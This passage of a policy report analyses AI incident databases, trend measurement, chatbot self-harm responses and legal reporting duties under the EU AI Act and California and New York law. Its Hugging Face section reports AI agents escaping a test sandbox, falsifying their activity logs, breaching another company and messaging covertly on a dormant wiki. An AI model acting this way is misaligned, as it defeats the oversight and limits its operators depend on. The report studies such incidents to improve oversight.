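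Their main example concerns conversations between American users and chatbots (the subject) in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (the opportunity). The question is how often the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it (the risk event) in these conversations, counted over a calendar year (the timeframe). Someone worried about teenagers or companion apps would need to ask a different question, and might well get a different answer.

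The researchers rank evidence in four tiers. Direct measurement from an authoritative source is best, followed by estimates that combine partial sources, and then by experts' judgement. If even experts can't agree on a range, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an answer. No one had published a direct count of the conversations, so the researchers built an estimate from partial sources:

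1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, the American share of them (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI chatbots. From these they estimated that American weekly users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied these users by OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for conversations with signs of suicidal planning.
3. They used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

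Their searches of AIID and AIM give a minimum for the real number of harms. The results differ enormously:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in AIM | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Matches in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Individual cases among AIID's matches | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Software's estimate of harms in AIID's matches | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,007–55,013 |
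| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations as a share of the total | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Someone who used AIM's raw matches would report that harm had risen almost tenfold. The software's estimate for AIID suggests a rise of at least 5,000-fold, nearly all of it from two composite stories. The more careful estimate is that harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds while the relevant conversations tripled. Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right answer.)

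The researchers call this trajectory "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling. If both were rising, they would call it "Escalating". When exposure is falling, they call the trajectory "Concentrating" if harm per exposure is rising and "Receding" if it is also falling.

#### How much the estimate can bear

The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying all relevant conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones gives back the average share of bad responses. If every month had twice as many users, both totals would double and the 0.56 would stay the same.

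This makes the result depend less on the rough user figures and more on what OpenAI measured. The company tested its models on "challenging" conversations, and a chatbot may respond badly less often in ordinary ones. If so, 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high, but the trend could still be right if the improvement in the tests carried over to ordinary use.

Another assumption is that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If they didn't improve at all and handled a third of the conversations in 2025, the average share of bad responses would be about 42% instead of 33%. Even under this rather pessimistic assumption, harm per conversation would have fallen to 70% of its 2024 level, at least if the other chatbots started at the same level as ChatGPT and didn't get worse.

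The choice of calendar years affects the apparent trend. The researchers' figures imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The yearly totals rise by two-thirds, but the weekly number ended close to where it began, even with seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

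They also estimated how certain the label was. They assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values from those ranges. The draws gave a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", 9.8% to "Escalating" and 31.6% to "Unclassifiable", which covers trends too close to flat to call. This is modest support for a claim that chatbots became safer.

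The published weight may be too low. Applying the rules in the paper's main text gives about 82% for "Mitigating" and about 4% for "Unclassifiable", so either a further rule affects the published figures or they contain a mistake. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers derived one from the other and many errors would affect both. But no simulation of this kind can show whether OpenAI's tests resemble real conversations, which is the biggest uncertainty.

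### When exposure is hard to measure

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report the miles driven, which provides an unusually good measure of exposure. Abraham and colleagues found that AIID's monthly count of incidents was roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles declined. They attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving.

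The evidence for a decline is weak. If there were no trend, chance would still produce a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time. The two datasets also don't quite match. The miles are from California, but AIID's incidents seem to include some from other places and some that involved Teslas with a human supervising.

Nobody reports how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues substituted the "stars" that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight projects, with less weight for older stars. They also used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. AIID's raw count stayed near zero until 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year earlier.

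The overall pattern stayed the same when old stars lost weight at different rates. But all these versions use stars, which measure programmers' interest better than they measure how many fakes people make. Subtracting the effect of searches to adjust for attention could also remove part of a real increase in deepfakes, because a real increase would lead more people to search for the word.

Exposure is even harder to measure for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and few people report attempts that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by counting everyone who might be a target as exposed. That number hardly changes from year to year, so it is a poor measure of how many people scammers call.

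### Breaks inside a series

Even if exposure is ignored, incidents must be counted the same way throughout for a count to show a trend. The OECD changed AIM's method in November 2024, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. If the old method would find 100 incidents in a month's news and the new one 180, the switch alone would raise the count by 80%.

The OECD's relabelling of older entries may only partly correct the earlier counts, because its methodology page mentions only incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. If the OECD relabels only those, it can remove entries that don't belong but can't add events that the old method missed. Counts for earlier years would then still be too low, and relabelling could make the rise look steeper. To find out, the OECD could run the new method on all the AI news from a few months before the change and compare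 the results with the original count.

This break falls within the period covered by the self-harm comparison. AIM used its old method for ten months of 2024, so some of the rise from 8 matches to 77 could come from the change in method.

#### Late additions

AIID's count for a past year can grow for a long time because editors keep finding older incidents. Our World in Data and the AI Index both warn readers about this. If an analyst downloads AIID in January 2027 and compares 2025 with 2026, editors will have had an extra 12 months to add late reports for 2025, so growth will look slower than it was.

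The AI Index may have avoided this problem. Its figure of 233 incidents for 2024 is apparently unchanged from its previous edition. If Stanford's researchers counted each year's incidents soon after the year ended, reports for both years had about the same time to come in. That would make the comparison fairer, although the figures would no longer match those on AIID's site.

Clearing a backlog can also look like a rise in incidents. If AIID's editors spent a month working through old submissions, a chart of new records by month of entry would show a spike. In a chart by incident date, those records would appear in earlier years instead.

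#### The date of the harm and the date of the record

Allmendinger and colleagues could find out when the harm began for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. For these incidents, the median delay between the start of the harm and the date in the database was 117 days. The middle half of the delays ranged from 5 to 485 days, so about a quarter were 16 months or longer.

A chart by record date will put many harms in the wrong year. A chart by start date avoids this, but its most recent year or so will be incomplete because some harms that have already begun are not yet in any database. These missing records alone often make the count appear to fall at the end of the chart.

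The choice of date can change a study's results. When Allmendinger and colleagues used the record date for every incident, 106 incidents moved from "not previously disclosed" to "previously disclosed" because companies had published new warnings between the two dates. The study's main finding still held. The researchers also warn that incidents dated only to a year are counted in its first quarter, which inflates first-quarter totals.

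Reporting delays also differ by type of harm. Abraham and colleagues give a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents and a median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot, but the difference is probably real. The deepfake count for any recent year will then be nearly complete while the car count is still growing, so deepfakes will seem to make up more of the total than they eventually do.

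Analysts can correct for reporting delays with nowcasting, which epidemiologists use to estimate recent cases of disease. Suppose a database usually receives 60% of its incidents within three months. If it has 30 incidents from the latest quarter, the final number will be about 30/0.6, or 50. The correction works only if delays stay about the same. If reporting speeds up and the database now receives 80% in that time, the right estimate is 37 or 38, and the estimate of 50 would show a false surge.

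Some dates are doubtful. An AIM record dated 27 November 2026 describes a surge in data breaches in South Korea, but its AI-written summary dates them to the first ten months of 2023. Either the summary has the wrong year or AIM has filed three-year-old breaches under November 2026.

### Whether stable biases cancel out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel when the same method covers both periods. The bias does cancel when a database records a constant share of harms. For example, if it records 10% of harms every year and harms rise from 100 to 150, it will show 10 and then 15. Both counts are far too low, but the 50% growth is correct.

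A bias that adds a fixed number of records each year distorts the percentage change in the count. If a database gains 10 genuine records one year and 15 the next, the rise is 50%. If it also gains 20 false records each year, the yearly counts will be 30 and 35, a rise of only 17%.

Nor do stable biases cancel in a total when the mix of harms changes. Suppose that a database records half of all car crashes and 1% of scams, and that these rates never change:

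| | Real harms, year 1 | Real harms, year 2 | Recorded, year 1 | Recorded, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Scams | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,100 | 2,100 | 60 | 70 |

Real harms rise by 91%, but the database shows a rise of 17%. The overall trend is badly wrong even though the trend for each type is correct. This is a serious problem for AI incidents because the mix of types has changed a great deal. According to TIME, since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

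The self-harm example also shows that biases can change over time. AIM had eight matches for one case in 2024 and 77 for three cases in 2025, or about 26 per case. These numbers are small, but if the ratio had stayed at eight, AIM would have had 24 matches in 2025. Most of the rise in its raw count therefore came from more repeats and composite stories. Long-running lawsuits probably explain some of this.

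California's crash reports allow a more direct test. If AIID recorded a steady share of crashes, its monthly count should rise and fall with the official one. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, and shifting AIID's series by two months to allow for late reporting raised it to 0.20.

The test suggests that month-to-month changes in AIID are almost useless for tracking self-driving car crashes. It doesn't prove that AIID's bias was unstable, because the database had between zero and four such incidents a month, so chance would produce a lot of variation even if it recorded a constant share. Yearly totals might agree better.

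Comparing shares within a database can remove some biases. *AI Hacking Incidents* records how much of each cyberattack the AI carried out itself. AI did some of the attack work with at least partial autonomy in none of the 27 attacks from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to 17 November (45%). If security firms had only published more reports of every kind in 2026, in the same proportions as before, the share would not have changed.

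Autonomous attacks have probably become a larger share of all attacks since 2025. Firms may also have become especially keen to publish reports of them, but for that to explain the whole rise, the chance of an autonomous attack being reported would have to have grown about four times as much as the chance for other attacks, which seems unlikely in one year. This kind of calculation is useful when someone suspects a bias but can't measure it. By the same reasoning, a 55% increase in the chance of recording an incident would explain the AI Index's whole rise for 2025, and an increase of that size is much easier to believe.

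### Checks for a trend claim

These checks apply to any claim that incidents are rising or falling. The right-hand column gives the result of each check for the AI Index's rise from 233 to 362.

| Check | Result for the AI Index's claim |
|---|---|
| Did the database use the same method in both periods? | Broadly yes, since human editors selected the incidents throughout |
| Did both periods have equal time to collect late reports? | Probably, if the 233 comes from the previous edition |
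| Does the trend survive removing repeats and composite stories? | Unknown |
| Does it hold for each main type of harm? | No; reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, according to TIME |
| Does it hold for different start and end dates? | Yes for whole years, since the count also rose in 2024 |
| Does a source that doesn't rely on news agree? | Partly; the survey found more incidents at affected organisations, but no increase in the share affected |
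| Could a plausible change in recording explain it? | Yes |
| Did harm grow faster than exposure? | Unknown, because no single measure of exposure fits all the incidents |

Different claims have to pass different checks. The claim that AIID recorded more incidents in 2025 needs only the first two, and the AI Index's claim seems to pass both. Anyone claiming that AI did more harm in total also has to show that a change in recording can't explain the rise, but doesn't need to know the exposure. A claim that AI became more dangerous to use has to pass the exposure check too, and the AI Index's figures can't support that claim.

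## What a shared record for policy would need

Combining AIID, AIAAIC and AIM widens coverage, but only among harms that someone has made public. A law can make companies report harms that no journalist knows about. A shared record for policymakers would therefore have to link the public databases to each other and, as far as confidentiality allows, to the reports that regulators receive.

### The legal duties to report

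*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? | Who receives the report |
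|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not in practice | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Yes | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
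| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 | A new state office |

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act seems to start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives these dates because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's start dates, doesn't list Article 73 among the exceptions,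 so on a plain reading the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it has nothing to apply to until the law classifies them.

Once the reporting rule applies, companies will be able to send an incomplete report and finish it later. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, national authorities must then notify the Commission immediately, so the Commission should eventually hold a nearly complete set of reports.

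Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking it. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also accept exact reporting deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

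California's law is much narrower. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The act reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
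3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm. An earlier version of New York's act had its own thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final version copies California's definition.

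### The breach of Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test, falsified some of their activity logs and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A senior official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

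The first three parts of the definition clearly don't fit, because nobody is known to have been hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth is more debatable. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Officials could still have decided that the falsified logs did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The office told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

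OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies two gaps that could leave a similar event unreported. The duty to report begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one it had never released. There is also no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that does no measurable harm. The German wiki case, in which agents spent two months passing messages on a dormant website, could be an example, although OpenAI reported it anyway.

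AIM has a record of the breach, AIID has one of related events, and the AI Office received a notification, but the state where OpenAI is based did not require a report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, and not from mandatory reporting.

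OpenAI itself has since asked for a stronger law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), but that may not be enough if companies withhold information. California sued OpenAI in November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company allegedly told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The AI Office doesn't seem to have a full list either. In the same month, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

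### How little the legal reports overlap with the databases

The next table compares the legal duties with the public databases on four cases. The entries are inferences from the written rules, except for the Hugging Face row and the existing database records.

| Event | Public databases | Article 73, once it applies | Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | AIM; related events in AIID | No | OpenAI notified the AI Office | No, according to officials |
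| A teenager dies after conversations with ChatGPT | AIM; would qualify for AIID | Probably not, as a general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system | Yes, if the company finds it reasonably likely that the model contributed | No |
| Air Canada's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a refund | AIID, AIAAIC and AIM | No | No, the harm is too small | No |
| A credit-scoring model unlawfully discriminates by postcode | Probably none | Yes, if the provider finds out | Only if it uses a general-purpose model with systemic risk | No |

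Most of what the public databases record will never lead to a legal report. The databases don't require severe harm, whereas the EU's duties cover only serious incidents, and the two American laws cover only deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or deception that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The laws could still help with cases like the credit model, which news-based databases are likely to miss. Article 73 would oblige the model's provider to report it if someone at the company notices the discrimination.

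The Code's deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, but someone outside the company may be the first to see a problem. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered what OpenAI's agents had done to the German wiki. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. To account for this, the Code has companies check news reports, social media and incident databases for serious incidents.

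Few people are allowed to read the legal reports. KQED points out that reporting an incident to California's emergency office does not make it public. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, though the office must publish an anonymized annual summary from January 2027. If only three or four companies file reports, that summary may not contain much. In Europe, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki case but would not say when, so outsiders can't check whether the report was late.

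The number of legal reports will also not equal the number of incidents, because under the Code a company that has several similar serious incidents in a short time may cover them all in its report on the first.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, a list of 29 fields that any country or organisation could use. It drew on AIID, AIM, the OECD's own scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. Seven of the fields are mandatory, including several about the harm.

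The fields fall into eight groups. This table shows how well the two curated databases could fill seven of them; the eighth is for any other information.

| Group | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details, such as title, description and date | Yes | Mostly, but often without an exact date |
| Harm, including type and severity | Types from MIT's software labels; severity from the MIT tracker | Harm labels, for those with access |
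| People and planet, including who was affected | Names the harmed parties but doesn't group them | Partly |
| Economic context, such as industry | For the few hundred incidents that CSET's analysts labelled | Yes |
| Data and input | Rarely | Rarely |
| AI model | Sometimes the product, rarely the version | Sometimes the product, rarely the version |
| Task and output | Partly | Partly, from its "purpose" field |

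AIID could probably complete the mandatory fields about harm for nearly every incident, since a language model has already labelled those incidents. But a completed form wouldn't show whether the information came from a company's logs or from a journalist's account of a lawsuit. News-based records also can't supply much information about training data or models, which engineers would need to prevent a repeat.

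No government seems to have made the framework its mandatory reporting form. When the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, it wrote that it sought alignment with both AIM and the framework. The Code of Practice has its own list, which includes a root cause analysis and any related data on near misses.

A common form would make reports easier to compare, but two people could still use it to report the same incident without knowing about each other's report. Even if AIID and AIM both adopted all 29 fields, they could still count the Air Canada case twice between them.

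### The parts of a reliable link

A dependable link between databases needs eight things, shown here for the Air Canada case.

| Part | What it would hold for Air Canada | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent shared identifier | One number attached to the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM records | Counting one incident three times |
| Published inclusion decisions | Each database accepted it, under a named version of its rules | Confusing an event that editors rejected with one they never saw |
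| Separate fields for harm, AI involvement and evidence | A fare the airline would not refund; wrong advice from a chatbot; a tribunal's ruling | Treating proof of harm as proof that AI caused it |
| Source addresses | The ruling and each news article | Treating three copies of one story as three confirmations |
| Event and record dates | The conversation in November 2022, the ruling in February 2024 and the day each database added its record | Putting one harm in two different years |
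| Versioned crosswalk | AIM's "economic or property" and MIT's "false or misleading information", with the version of each scheme | Mistaking new labels for a change in harm |
| Hand-labelled test set | A person's confirmation that the three records match | Publishing a total without knowing how many duplicates remain |
| Public log of merges and splits | Who linked the records, when and why | Losing track of an incident when its number changes |

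A shared identifier needs a "part of" link as well as a "same incident" link. If seven families sue a chatbot company together, AIM may have one record for the lawsuit while AIID has seven for the deaths. With only a "same incident" link, an editor would have to merge the seven deaths into one incident or leave the lawsuit as an eighth. A "part of" link avoids both problems by connecting each death to the lawsuit while keeping its own record. It would also work for composite stories whose individual cases already have records.

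Identifiers must stay usable after a correction. If editors discover that incident 40 was two separate crashes, they should give the crashes new numbers, 85 and 86, and keep a page at 40 that points to both. If they reused 40 for one of the crashes, an older study that cited incident 40 would seem to refer to that crash alone.

Of the eight parts, published inclusion decisions are probably the least familiar. If an event is missing from AIID, a researcher can't currently tell whether the editors rejected it, are still considering it or never heard of it, and only the last is a gap in coverage. A public list of rejections could spread false accusations, but it could be limited to the source's URL and a short reason, such as "no AI involvement".

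Building the test set would take the most work. If software finds about 80% of real matches, researchers need around 250 known matches to measure that figure to within five percentage points. They could find these by choosing AIID incidents at random and searching the other databases for each one by hand. If a third of the incidents have a match, 750 searches would be enough. At 20 minutes each, that is 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Checking random pairs would take much longer, because if one pair in 10,000 is a real match, researchers would have to read 2.5 million pairs. The test set should also include many obscure and non-English cases, since famous ones are easier to match.

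### Vulnerabilities, aircraft and drugs

Computer security has had shared identifiers since 1999, when the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme began giving each publicly known software flaw a number. Hundreds of organisations, including many software companies, can now issue the numbers, each for an agreed range of products. Each flaw that can be fixed separately generally gets its own number. If two numbers describe the same flaw, the programme rejects one but keeps its page, with a note pointing to the other.

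AI incident databases could copy most of this procedure. The rule for what counts as one item is harder to copy, because a CVE number identifies a flaw, not an event. Criminals may use one flaw in thousands of attacks, but it still has one number. A flaw is also easier to verify than an event, because anyone with the software can test for it, while nobody can rerun a conversation that ended in a death two years ago.

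A European regulation requires pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation to report certain safety problems within 72 hours. National authorities store the reports in a common format and send them to a central European repository. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration runs a programme that combines accident records, voluntary reports and airlines' flight data. AI has nothing like an aircraft's registration number, which identifies the aircraft in every database. An AI product can change overnight and keep its name. A bad credit decision is also easier to hide than a plane crash.

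In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the month of an event but not the day. This confidentiality encourages people to admit mistakes, but it also makes it difficult for an outsider to tell whether two reports describe the same near miss.

Drug safety reporting has the most similar problem with duplicates. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may each report the same bad reaction, and each report can then pass through several national systems. The international reporting format therefore includes a worldwide case number that is supposed to stay with a report whenever someone forwards it. Some duplicates still have different numbers because the patient and the doctor may report separately.

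In *Duplicate Detection in Adverse Drug Reaction Surveillance* (2007), Norén, Orre and colleagues tested a statistical matching method on the World Health Organization's database of adverse drug reaction reports. The method found 63% of the real duplicates, and 71% of the matches it proposed were correct. Those records had standard fields for the drug, the reaction and the patient's age and sex. AI incident records have fewer comparable fields, though their longer descriptions give modern language models more text to compare.

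Drug regulators mainly use reports of side effects to find possible dangers, which they then investigate with better data. They don't assume that a drug with twice as many reports is twice as dangerous, since more people may take it or news coverage may have made doctors more alert to its side effects. Policymakers could sensibly treat AI incident counts the same way. But drug regulators can often check prescription records to find out how many people took a drug, while for most AI harms there are no similar records of how many people used the system.

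### How reliable the record must be

The record doesn't need to be equally good for every purpose.

| Use | Mistakes that matter most | What the record needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Missing or late records | Source addresses and a clear statement of the evidence |
| Choosing priorities | Gaps and duplicates that affect some harms more than others | Estimates of coverage and duplication for each type of harm |
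| Measuring trends | Changes in how people find, count or label incidents | Both dates, version numbers and saved copies |
| Triggering legal duties | False claims about a particular company | Direct evidence and a chance for the company to reply |

The public databases are already useful for early warning. A safety engineer who reads about a new kind of voice scam loses very little if AIM lists it twice.

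Choosing priorities takes more care, though small errors rarely matter when the gap between two harms is large. Suppose duplicates could inflate the count for one harm by up to 50% relative to another. If the first harm has 300 records and the second has 100, the first would still have at least twice as many after correction. If the first has only 120, the order could easily be wrong. Uneven coverage can cause much larger errors than duplicates, so even a three-to-one gap is weak evidence of which harm is more common if one takes place in public and the other in private conversations.

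A claim about a trend needs a separate test set for each period. If a combined record grew from 100 entries to 155 in a year while the share of duplicates rose from 10% to 20%, the number of distinct incidents would have grown from 90 to 124, an increase of 38% rather than 55%. A single test set covering both years would not show the rise in duplicates, because it would give only an average rate.

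A count or database entry should not be enough to establish that a company broke the law, because AIID records allegations and AIM doesn't verify the news it uses. But an entry can be a reasonable basis for asking questions. Under the Code of Practice, a company that finds a credible report about its model in AIID would have to investigate, and the reporting deadline would presumably start once it knew that its model was involved. A false entry would lead to an unnecessary investigation, which seems acceptable if editors correct their mistakes quickly.

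### Proposals for better reporting

Most published proposals try to get more incidents reported, and fewer deal with linking the reports afterwards.

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET argued in 2024 for a hybrid system that combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. This is a good way to find different kinds of harm, since companies have the logs and victims know what happened to them. It would produce many duplicates, as in drug safety reporting, so the system needs shared identifiers from the start. In a 2025 paper, Dixon and Frase proposed standard components for mandatory reports, including the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people affected and the context. They count near misses as incidents, which neither the OECD nor the AI Act does.

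GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Two are to cover near misses and to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation or internal use. These changes would probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California. The brief also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source, rules on what data developers must keep, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. These three would improve the evidence that AI was involved, which is often the weakest part of a public record. The other two are a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, and a requirement that developers plan fixes, with follow-up checks and lessons for the rest of the industry.

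None of the seven is specifically about the public databases. Lessons that regulators share only with other developers would not help a researcher tell whether an AIID record is correct.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a post from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize New York's law for identifying the models it covers by the money and computing power spent on training them. They argue that the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. The developer of an open-weight model often can't see what happens after someone downloads it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy the models. They also call for cheaper ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

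This seems right for harms that only a deployer can see, but it makes linking reports more important. If a hospital, its software supplier and the model's developer all report the same wrong diagnosis, a regulator will have three reports of one incident.

In 2022, McGregor and colleagues proposed three-part identifiers that begin with the organisation that assigned the number, so a hospital regulator and AIID could each have an incident 500. Specialists could then run their own databases and still refer to each other's incidents. But these identifiers don't prevent duplicate records. If the regulator and AIID both record the same wrong diagnosis, it will have two valid identifiers until someone links them. The CVE programme reduces this problem by assigning each organisation its own range of products. That would be hard for AI incidents, because a chatbot's bad medical advice could belong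 in a health database, a chatbot database or both.

A practical first step would be a public file that lists which AIID, AIAAIC and AIM records describe the same incident. It would need no new law or agreement on definitions. *genai incidents* already publishes a log of its own merges, and Allmendinger and colleagues have already done much of the matching for their study.

### Confidentiality, cost and control

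Companies may worry that regulators or victims will use their reports against them. The Commission's template for general-purpose models states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This offers some reassurance but doesn't stop anyone from suing. The US Federal Aviation Administration goes further by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA. A similar safe harbour for AI should not cover deliberate concealment, because that would reward the companies that most need investigating.

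Regulators could make confidential reports useful without publishing them, by searching AIID for each incident that companies report and publishing only how many of them matched. If 10 of 40 reported incidents were in AIID, researchers would learn that it had captured a quarter of them. The Code's list of required information doesn't include an incident's identifier in a public database, and adding it would make the search much easier.

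A shared record also needs to protect victims. A person's name is very strong evidence that two records match, but a linked record that gathers every article about a victim of sexual deepfakes could make the abuse worse. Editors can use the name to decide whether records match and leave it out of the public file.

The work of linking looks manageable. AIM's counter has been rising by about 24 entries a day. If software suggests the most likely matches and an editor needs two minutes for each new entry, the daily work takes about 50 minutes. Checking all 19,533 existing entries at that speed would take about 650 hours, or 16 weeks for one full-time person. Some cases would take much longer, and the software would miss some matches, but even several times this much work would cost little compared with what governments spend on other safety records. Funding it every year is harder. AIID depends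 heavily on one editor, and a list of links that nobody updates would soon become misleading.

Central control is a more serious concern, because whoever decides what counts as one incident can change the totals. A government might prefer a lower total and an advocacy group a higher one. A central record could also lose its funding. In April 2025, the CVE programme came within about a day of losing its US government funding. Both risks are good reasons to keep the databases separate and publish the links between them. Each database would keep its own rules, and anyone could copy the file of links, dispute a match or publish a rival version. If two versions gave totals of 9,000 and 7,500 incidents, readers could look up the matches that explain the difference.

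It may also be too early for standards. Matias and Zhang argue nearly the opposite, that transparency efforts will be unreliable until someone develops standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. Both concerns have some merit, but they apply to different parts of a record. Definitions of harm and categories of AI will keep changing, so editors should give each version a number. The databases could agree now on how to record the date of a conversation or the web address of a court ruling, because neither depends on a theory of AI.
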